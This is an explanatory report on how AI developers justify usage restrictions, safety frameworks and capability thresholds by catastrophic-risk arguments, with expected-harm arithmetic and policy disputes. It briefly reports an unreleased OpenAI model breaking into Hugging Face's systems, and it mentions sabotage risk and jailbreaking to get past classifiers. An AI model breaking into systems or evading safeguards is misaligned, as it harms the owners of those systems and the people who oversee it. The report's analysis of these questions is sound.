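# Catastrophic-Risk Rationales Behind AI Developers' Usage Restrictions

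## What developers restrict and the argument from catastrophe

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respectively, each publish a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the company's models. They also build limits into the products themselves. Many of these limits concern familiar wrongs such as fraud, harassment and piracy. Others concern catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause mass deaths or very large economic damage, most often through a biological weapon or a large cyberattack.

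Developers cite the danger of catastrophe to justify some of their most intrusive limits, which can interrupt legitimate work by biologists and security engineers. Critics suspect other motives, since calling a product dangerous also advertises its power, and rules made in the name of safety can hamper competitors or win influence with regulators. Restrictions vary widely, and the argument from catastrophe supports only some of them.

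### Kinds of restriction

The weakest kind of restriction is a promise to follow the usage policy, which is part of the terms of service that anyone opening an account accepts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud provider or inside another company's app. The policy can't stop anyone from typing a prohibited request, but it gives the company grounds to act afterwards. Anthropic's staff monitor use and may warn, slow down, suspend or expel a customer. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the new text with the previous one and found that Anthropic used to act if it learned of a violation and now acts if it suspects one. Google looks for violations with automated systems and human review, according to the help page for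 its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests by rewarding them for declining, so that the model can refuse without an outside check. Users can often get round this training by disguising what they want, a practice called jailbreaking. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without permission, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid even "unsolicited safety testing".

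Because models trained to refuse restricted requests sometimes answer them anyway, developers add classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and trigger a block when they detect restricted content. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains how this works on Fable, the company's most capable line of models on general sale. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages and attached files, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. In most cases the user then gets a fallback, an answer from a less capable Claude model with a notice of the switch. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer. Anthropic calls the blocks "intentionally broad" and acknowledges false positives, harmless requests that a classifier blocks. It currently does not recommend Fable for professional biology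 or drug development.

Some customers can apply for looser limits. Under verified access, which companies also call trusted access, a developer vets users and gives them capabilities it withholds from the public. Anthropic runs one such programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Governments can negotiate further exceptions. Anthropic may write contracts that tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, and OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case.

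Anthropic also keeps a list of supported regions and forbids customers to pass access on to people elsewhere. Rules based on a user's identity or location work only if the company can verify those facts, and often it can't. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and that the company withdrew both from everyone because it had no quick way to check identities. A revised policy lets Anthropic ask consumers, but not business customers, to verify their identity.

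The most complete restriction is to withhold a model from release. Some developers publish safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they treat as dangerous and how they plan to respond to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to deploy a model that crosses certain capability thresholds until adequate safeguards are in place.

All of this depends on the developer running the model on computers it controls. The maker of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, can ask for good behaviour but has few ways to enforce it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that the documentation of only 106 mentioned a usage policy. They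 doubt that such a policy binds anyone unless the licence itself incorporates it. The common open-source licences grant broad, unconditional rights that are incompatible with such a policy, and the maker usually cannot monitor how people use their copies.

### What the policies forbid, and on what ground

The table below sorts the main prohibitions in the two policies already introduced and in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) by the reason that best justifies each one. The companies rarely give a reason for a particular clause, so the sorting involves some judgement.

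| Ground | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; making pathogens deadlier; disrupting power, water or emergency services; tools to break into many systems at once | Weapons of every kind, in a single line; abusive cyber activity | No clause naming weapons; malware and disruption of infrastructure |
| Ordinary harm | Harassment, scams, promotion of self-harm, disinformation, deceptive political messages | Harassment, scams, promotion of self-harm, gambling for money, political campaigning | Harassment, scams, self-harm, deception about elections |
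| Legal duty | Child sexual abuse material, infringement of intellectual property, biometric sorting by race or belief | Child sexual abuse material, infringement of intellectual property, crime prediction from profiling alone | Child sexual abuse material, infringement of intellectual property, biometrics without legally required consent |
| Protection of the business | Stolen payment methods, unauthorised resale, training other models on Claude's outputs | Training substitute models on outputs, extracting protected reasoning, unapproved resale of access | Abuse of Google's services, getting round its safety filters |

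Catastrophic risks take up a small share of these policies. Three of the fifteen sections of universal prohibitions in Anthropic's policy (on infrastructure, hacking and weapons) deal with acts that could kill thousands of people, but they also cover much smaller harms. The hacking section, for example, covers putting spyware on a partner's phone. OpenAI gives weapons one entry in a list of twelve, between terrorism and illicit goods. Google's policy does not mention weapons.

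Despite that last omission, someone who asked Gemini to help build a biological weapon would break Google's ban on facilitating illegal activities. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five developers' terms as of November 2025 and recorded weapons clauses only for Anthropic and OpenAI, with blanks for Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But the paper took its categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings, which makes any company that drafts in broader terms look more permissive than it is.

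Some "legal duty" clauses closely follow statutes. For example, OpenAI's wording on crime prediction and on inferring emotions at work or school follows the European Union AI Act's list of banned practices. Other clauses don't fit a single rationale. Anthropic and Google forbid sexually explicit content, but OpenAI has no general ban on it for adults, which suggests a choice about what sort of product to sell. OpenAI defends its ban on training substitute models by arguing that capabilities can pass to the new model without the safeguards, but the ban also protects it from competitors.

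The Fable classifiers switch users to a weaker model for requests involving offensive hacking, biology that Anthropic considers dual-use (serving both beneficial and harmful ends), or a narrow set of tasks in developing AI models. They don't do this for fraud, harassment or political deception, which take up far more of the written policy. So the argument from catastrophe matters most for the restrictions the software enforces, which users cannot simply ignore.

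### Anthropic's August 2025 update

Anthropic's August 2025 revision of its usage policy, which took effect on 15 September 2025, tightened some rules and loosened others. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) covered weapons in the same section as illegal drugs and human trafficking, and one clause forbade making, designing or selling weapons, explosives and other systems meant to kill or injure. ConductAtlas, which tracks company terms, preserves the new weapons clause in its entry *Anthropic Usage Policy*. The clause names biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. It also covers precursors, delivery methods, evasion of purchasing controls, and changes that would help a weapon escape detection or medical countermeasures.

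Anthropic's usage policy had covered hacking in two lines of its privacy section and mentioned malware under fraud, but the 2025 revision gave hacking its own section. In *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic attributed this change to rapid progress in models that carry out tasks by themselves, and to the opportunities this created for malware and abuse at scale. It continued to allow work that strengthens security, such as looking for flaws in a system with the owner's consent.

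Anthropic's political rules, by contrast, became looser. The 2024 policy forbade customers to promote any candidate, party, issue or position, or to lobby officials. Anthropic said it had chosen a blanket ban when nobody knew how AI-written content would affect democratic processes, and that users had since found it an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. The 2025 version instead forbade deception, disrupting elections and targeting voters. Rijo found that by November 2026 Anthropic had also dropped the flat ban on personalised targeting. OpenAI, facing the same risk, still prohibits political campaigning and lobbying.

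The change to the weapons clause was smaller than it looks, because using Claude to design a nuclear bomb would have broken the 2024 rules too. Naming such weapons shows customers and enforcement staff what Anthropic worries about most, and it probably shortens arguments over borderline cases. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, an August 2025 article in The Verge, noted that Anthropic left the weapons clause out of its announcement. The omission is only weak evidence against the idea that the company wrote the clause for publicity, because it had already announced special protections against such weapons that May.

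The current policy is more specific and separately prohibits altering biological or chemical agents to make them deadlier, easier to transmit or harder to treat. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarification, but also mentions new patterns of misuse in weapons development over the preceding year.

### The argument in four premises

Tightening on weapons while relaxing on politics makes sense if a company weighs how bad the harm could be against how many people the rule obstructs. The argument from catastrophe does this weighing explicitly. It has four premises:

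1. The harm would be extreme.
2. The model gives real uplift, meaning that a person does substantially better at the harmful task with the model than with the internet and other existing tools.
3. The restriction lowers the chance of the harm.
4. The expected gain from lowering it exceeds the cost to legitimate users.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defends the first two for biology. Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond its initial target. Synthetic DNA has become cheaper and laboratory kits more standard, so attackers are now held back less by the difficulty of getting materials and more by a lack of know-how. A sufficiently advanced model might talk a novice through a failed experiment, which a website full of contradictory information cannot do.

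In symbols, a developer should restrict a use if

(p0 − p1) × H > C

where p0 is the chance of catastrophe in a given period without the rule, p1 the chance with it, H the size of the harm and C the cost of the rule over the same period, in the same units as H. The first premise says that H is large. The third says that p0 − p1 is greater than zero, and the fourth is the inequality itself.

The model's uplift limits how much a restriction can reduce risk. Let b be the chance of catastrophe if the model did not exist. Attackers can always work without the model, so, setting aside any help it gives to defenders, no restriction on its use can push p1 below b. A restriction can therefore reduce the risk by at most p0 − b, the extra danger the model created. If there is no uplift, even a perfect block achieves nothing. A restriction also achieves little when the uplift is large but attackers can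 evade the block or switch to another company's model, because p1 then stays close to p0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack with an engineered virus would kill a million people, and that blocking certain biology questions would lower the annual chance of such an attack by 1 in 100,000. The block would then avert an expected 10 deaths a year (1,000,000 ÷ 100,000). If it also slowed medical research enough to cause 5 deaths a year, it would still prevent more deaths than it caused, so the argument would support the block.

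If the reduction were a hundred times smaller, at 1 in 10 million a year, the expected gain would fall to 0.1 deaths a year, and the rule would cause fifty times as many deaths as it prevented. If the reduction were a hundred times larger than the original figure, at 1 in 1,000, the rule would avert 1,000 expected deaths a year and be worth having even if it did far more damage to research. These cases differ only in a probability that nobody can observe. Anthropic places AI-assisted biological attacks among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledges in a footnote that people inside the company debate both the size of the risk and their ability to estimate it meaningfully.

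One way to handle the uncertainty is to average the three figures. Giving them equal weight yields a reduction of roughly 1 in 3,000 a year, or about 337 expected deaths averted, nearly all of it from the most pessimistic figure. Defenders of restrictions think this is the right way to treat a danger one can't rule out. A sceptic can reply that the one-third weight on the highest figure is itself a guess, and that if H is large enough, a guess will justify almost any rule. The sceptic seems right that the arithmetic settles little by itself. Much of the dispute is about experiments on what novices can do with a model, because the results can make the highest figure more or less credible, even though they don't measure p0.

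OpenAI uses a related test to decide which dangers its framework should track. Each danger must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, the relevant capability must be measurable, and the harm must be large enough. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, which helps explain why developers want to block some requests in advance but are content to respond to others by suspending the account later. And the outcome must be "net new", meaning that an attacker could not have achieved it with existing tools and without advanced AI.

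OpenAI suggests using the tools of 2021 as the baseline for "existing tools". Because that date is fixed, a model's uplift over the baseline stays the same as capable models from other developers spread, even though the benefit of any one company blocking requests may shrink towards nothing. The second premise can therefore hold for a developer when the third does not.

None of OpenAI's five criteria concerns C, the loss to users, but other developers' policies do consider it. Anthropic describes its usage policy as an attempt at "an optimal balance" between beneficial uses and potential harms. Google reserves the right to make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, which applies the same inequality to justify an exception rather than a restriction. Product design can also reduce C. A biologist who receives an answer from a slightly weaker fallback model loses less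 than one who receives a refusal, and if the weaker model offers an attacker little uplift, the developer has reduced C while giving up little protection.

### How large a harm counts as catastrophic

The official definitions set H at quite different levels. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, and says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used nearly the same figures: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it.

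California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for advanced AI developers, sets a much lower threshold. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law excludes risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, so it has its own rough uplift test.

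The gap between 50 casualties and several thousand matters to the argument. Suppose again that a rule leads to 5 deaths a year. To justify those deaths, it has to lower the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 200,000. For an attack that kills 2,000, the reduction has to be 1 in 400, and for one that kills 50, 1 in 10. A broad block on biology questions therefore looks reasonable as protection against a pandemic but excessive as protection against an attack at the threshold of SB 53. However, the California law uses its definition to determine which risks large developers must assess and report on, and does not tell them which requests to refuse.

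The companies also differ over which dangers they count as catastrophic. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned systems (AI that acts against its makers' intentions) in high-stakes settings. Anthropic assesses cyber risk under a separate compliance framework.

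### Reasons and motives

A reason for a rule is a consideration that counts in its favour, whoever puts it forward, while a motive is what moved people to adopt it. The inequality above includes only reasons and has no term for the developer's own gain. Suppose an executive backs a biology block solely because talk of danger will impress investors. The block is still justified if it averts 10 expected deaths a year and leads to 5 others. A rule that averts only 0.1 expected deaths a year and leads to 5 others is bad, even if the executive who made it sincerely fears pandemics.

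Showing that a company profits from its restrictions therefore refutes none of the four premises, but it does affect how far to believe the company's claims about them. Developers run many of the tests for uplift, define severe harm and count their own false positives, so outsiders must take much on trust, and a firm that gains from a high estimate of p0 deserves less of that trust. The same firm also has an incentive to find the danger small, because blocked requests annoy paying customers.

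Motives also help explain rules that poorly match their stated reasons. Anthropic justifies the blocks on its Fable models by the danger that users could create bioweapons or large-scale cyberattacks. That danger accounts for the blocks on biology and hacking, but not obviously for those on designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. These need either a separate argument from catastrophe or a different explanation.

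## How safety frameworks turn a capability finding into a restriction

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use safety frameworks, which they adopted voluntarily, to decide which model capabilities need special safeguards. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require similar frameworks from large developers, a change that Anthropic (2026) counts among the successes of its own policy.

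The companies revise their safety frameworks often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training practices as still in progress.

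### From threat scenario to product rule

OpenAI's approach to biological weapons shows how a concern about misuse becomes a product restriction. The company starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might do severe harm and how a model could help them. Here the attacker is a "novice", anyone with basic relevant technical training, who wants to make a known biological or chemical agent.

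OpenAI derives a capability threshold from the scenario. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers unprecedented dangers, such as a model helping an expert develop a new pathogen.

Staff then run automated tests on the model and compare the scores with levels chosen in advance. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include laboratory troubleshooting. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could extract after getting past the refusals. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can turn to slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to get dangerous help from the model. It treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since users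 may later find better ways to work with the model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments, weighs the scores against other evidence and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. The company's top leadership can then accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

If the model has crossed the High threshold, OpenAI commits not to release it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company can argue that the safeguards meet this standard in several ways, and each leads to a different product rule. If it argues that attackers cannot get the help they want, it needs refusals and classifiers that resist jailbreaking. If it argues that it will catch attackers before they do too much harm, it needs to monitor use and suspend accounts. If it argues that only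 trustworthy people have access to the capability, it needs to vet users.

None of the three frameworks specifies which questions about viruses a model should answer. Engineers decide that when they train a classifier and choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Two companies could therefore adopt the same capability threshold and block very different requests, and a biologist who finds a block too broad may still agree with the threshold.

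Google follows a similar sequence but adds an early warning. Its staff set an "alert threshold" to flag models that may reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, they examine it more closely and draw up a response, which may be new safeguards or, if they judge that the model is still far from dangerous, a revised alert threshold. A model that reaches the real threshold needs a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that it is safe enough to release.

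Anthropic relies less on fixed tests. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out what its models can do, what protections they have, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

### The biological and cyber thresholds

The table paraphrases the three companies' thresholds. "Weights" are a model's parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

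| Developer and level | What the model can do | What the developer plans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for jailbreaks, protection of weights |
| Anthropic, novel biological or chemical weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses; advice to governments on early detection |
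| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Separate compliance framework |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give novices meaningful help in making known threats | Safeguards against misuse before release; protection of weights |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering of a biological threat without human help | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
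| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Same as for High in biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
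| Google, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, lower level | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Proportionate safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk |
| Google, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, critical level | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Safeguards backed by a safety case; protection of weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups |
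| Google, cyber, critical level | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Same as for the critical level above |

Because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, the hacking blocks on its Fable models must be based on other documents. The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline makes the same model look less dangerous, because the baseline tools already provide some of the same help.

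A developer can also drop a danger at the first step, when it chooses which capabilities to track. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from the capabilities it formally tracks to a list for further research. It reasoned that building a bomb takes fissile material, special equipment and classified knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons.

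### Claude Opus 4 and the move to precaution

Anthropic based the first version of its policy, in September 2023, on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, the company would apply a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. Most models at the time needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that posed dangers such as helping people with modest skill and resources make chemical or biological weapons.

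At first Anthropic specified in advance which tests would show that a model had reached a threshold. It dropped this approach in October 2024 because such tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and because its best tests changed too quickly for the board to approve each one. From then on the company had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. A model with ambiguous scores therefore got extra protections, which it would not have received under a rule that required proof of danger.

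Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so it activated ASL-3 protections without having established that the model had crossed it. Anthropic later described this kind of situation as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, since a model can answer questions about a pathogen without being much help to a novice in a laboratory.

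Anthropic's (2026) update log for the policy includes its October 2024 plan for the protections. The plan allowed looser limits for vetted users and called for classifiers that would update their score as the model wrote each fragment of text. A slower system would review conversations afterwards, with a small model scanning for anything suspicious and a stronger one analysing what it found. Staff would also look for new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers to stop them. Biologists whose questions resembled a weapon-maker's now faced an automatic filter as well as the model's own training to refuse.

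Weighing the harm averted against the cost can also justify acting before the evidence is in. A restriction is then worth having if

q × G > C

where q is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, G the expected deaths a year that the restriction averts if it has, and C again the cost, here in deaths a year. Take the earlier invented figures of 10 deaths averted and 5 caused. The developer should then restrict the model only if it has more likely than not crossed the threshold. If G is 1,000, a probability above 1 in 200 is enough. For extreme harms, then, a developer that waits for proof waits too long.

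"Cannot rule out" doesn't indicate how large q is, though. If q is 1 in 1,000 and G is again 1,000, the restriction averts one expected death a year and causes five. At that probability, a developer could honestly say it cannot rule out the danger and still be wrong to restrict the model. The companies don't publish an estimate of q, so outsiders can't check whether a given restriction averts more expected deaths than it causes.

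Another reason for precaution is that clear evidence takes a long time to gather. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to measure its models' effect, but such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish, so a developer that waited for a clear answer would have one only for an older model.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the companies' safety commitments closely, raised an objection in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He argued that misuse in biology and hacking is relatively low-stakes while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the developer can then withdraw the model. The reply is that a single case may be enough to cause a catastrophe, since withdrawing the model wouldn't stop a contagious virus that was already spreading. Stein-Perlman's argument seems stronger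 for hacking, where a wave of small attacks could give the developer warning.

OpenAI now reasons much as Anthropic does. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg in December that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. In August 2026, OpenAI announced tighter controls on Astra, then an unreleased model, because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability after a few days of tests (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

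### What precaution costs

Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 protections in place at "reasonable costs" to its operations. OpenAI gives more detail about its own precautions in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It says it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their outputs. If monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm.

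OpenAI tightened its controls partly because of uncertainty about Astra and partly because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The controls affected OpenAI's own researchers, whereas much of the burden of precautions against customer misuse falls on people with legitimate questions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given a comparable figure for that burden.

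Precaution also weakens a developer's case for asking others to act. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, it restricted a model because it wasn't sure whether the model had crossed one, which it admits makes "a weak external case" for asking others to do the same.

These restrictions are also hard to lift. If the quick tests can't rule out a dangerous capability in one model, they are unlikely to rule it out in a more capable successor, and Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Better evidence, such as trials that measure what novices achieve with a model, could in principle justify lifting the restrictions. Until then they stay in place, and the developer has little reason to revisit the decision unless customers complain.

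### Where the chain is loose

Most of the thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe". Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI doesn't specify whether its High threshold for biology requires a model to enable 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or all of them. He also criticized OpenAI for requiring safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without specifying what level of assurance would be sufficient.

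Thresholds that include numbers can still be vague. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if, among other possibilities, AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include that automation. Anthropic clarified this threshold in April 2026 and revised it again in July, explaining that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. Vague wording may be unavoidable while the science is at an early stage, but it makes the result depend on who interprets it.

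The company itself nearly always judges whether a capability finding calls for a restriction. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it decides a release warrants them. Google leaves the judgement to "the appropriate governance function". Anthropic requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and leaves out so much that the public can't assess it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review.

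Outsiders can find it hard to establish even who staffs these assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

A company that interprets its own rules can also change them when they become inconvenient. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the effect on safety minimal, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed the security half of its ASL-3 standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that theft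 by one of a few employees would add little to that danger. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change just before it activated ASL-3 that month, when the requirement would have taken effect.

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development of a model with Critical hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI suspected, but had not confirmed, that its model Astra was at that level. It paused the work that fell short of its new security controls and let some training and evaluation continue. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether the controls, which OpenAI announced in a blog post, count as the safeguards it had to specify, and that was also for OpenAI to decide.

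### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Critics have accused Anthropic of breaking its own policy over Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 but gave only to selected organisations. If Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, version 3.0 of the policy required it to publish a discussion of the model's risks. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it was using internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

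Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. It published its risk discussion on 7 April, when it announced the model. By then many of its launch partners, a group that included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had been using Mythos for several weeks.

The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic was in breach. Anthropic's 7 April documents cited the rule on newly released models, which suggests that it regarded the launch as a public deployment. The launch extended access to more than 40 other organisations but not to the general public. According to the post, there is no principled reason why giving the model to those organisations should count as public deployment when giving it to the launch partners did not.

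A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model. On that reading, the rule had not yet applied, and the passage in Anthropic's documents may have been left over from an earlier plan for a general release. Another commenter rejected this defence, writing that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it doesn't want people to hold it to them.

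The author is less sure about the 30-day rule. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Mythos as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it is unclear whether such an increase counts as significant. The 30 days also start only when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy set no deadline for doing so.

The author seems to have the stronger argument on the first rule, because Anthropic's own documents treated the April launch as the trigger. The lapse, if it was one, probably did little direct harm, since it delayed a document by a few weeks. The author also thinks the details matter little in themselves, and worries more about whether a company that plans to manage far harder decisions can follow its own rules. Version 3.4 still starts the 30-day period when Anthropic makes its determination, and it still does not define public deployment.

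### Clauses that depend on rivals

All three companies allow competitors' behaviour to affect their own safeguards. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical capability model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

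OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. OpenAI does not attach the same conditions to that judgement. Google similarly reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if other companies' models are equally capable and have few protections. It does not promise to announce when it has relied on this reasoning or to keep stronger protections than those companies.

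Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

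Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results had weakened the public case for action, governments had come to favour growth and competitiveness over safety, and some of the protections needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promises by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

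These clauses rest on a collective-action argument. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Suppose four companies have equally capable models, two of them without safeguards, and an attacker needs only one unprotected model. If only one of those two companies adds safeguards, the danger stays the same because the attacker will use the other's model. If both add them, the extra danger from unprotected models disappears. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its own safeguards would achieve nothing, even though safeguards at all four would achieve a great deal.

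Anthropic concludes that the industry needs common rules, ideally enforced by an outside body. But the same example shows why critics worry about safety policies that take competitors' behavior into account. Each unprotected company can cite the other as a reason to do nothing, and safety falls to the level of the least careful serious competitor. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than that competitor, but this requires very little if the competitor has no safeguards.

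Stein-Perlman, usually a harsh critic of OpenAI, welcomed its clause. He doesn't trust the company to stay ahead of its competitors, but he thinks a public admission is better than backing down quietly, and that the clause makes such an admission easier. Anthropic's policy has a comparable check. If comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve, and the Risk Report must explain how the comparison affected the decision.

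Anthropic also retains two promises to delay, but only for models past its research-automation threshold. If it has a clear lead, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its serious competitors can make such an argument, it will match their precautions before going ahead. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation the collective-action argument describes. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

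The rewrite had less effect on the restrictions that users now face. Anthropic says it will apply classifiers and other ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons regardless of what competitors do. Its commitments are looser for more capable models, for which it now publishes goals and grades its own progress. Its experience with ASL-3 counts against that approach, because the company says the old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers by making safeguards a condition of release.

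## Evidence that AI models help people make biological weapons

The strictest limits on biology assume that a model meaningfully helps someone trying to make a weapon. Researchers can't test this directly, so they measure how well people and models do on legal tasks that resemble parts of the work. Models outscore specialists on written tests and help novices a great deal with work at a computer, but the only large laboratory trial found no significant benefit.

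### Models against specialists

The quickest way to gather evidence is to test a model alone. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Open-weight models have since done similarly well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which Reflection AI published with its first open-weight model, compares 13 such models on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%, on a test where 31% is enough to beat the median specialist.

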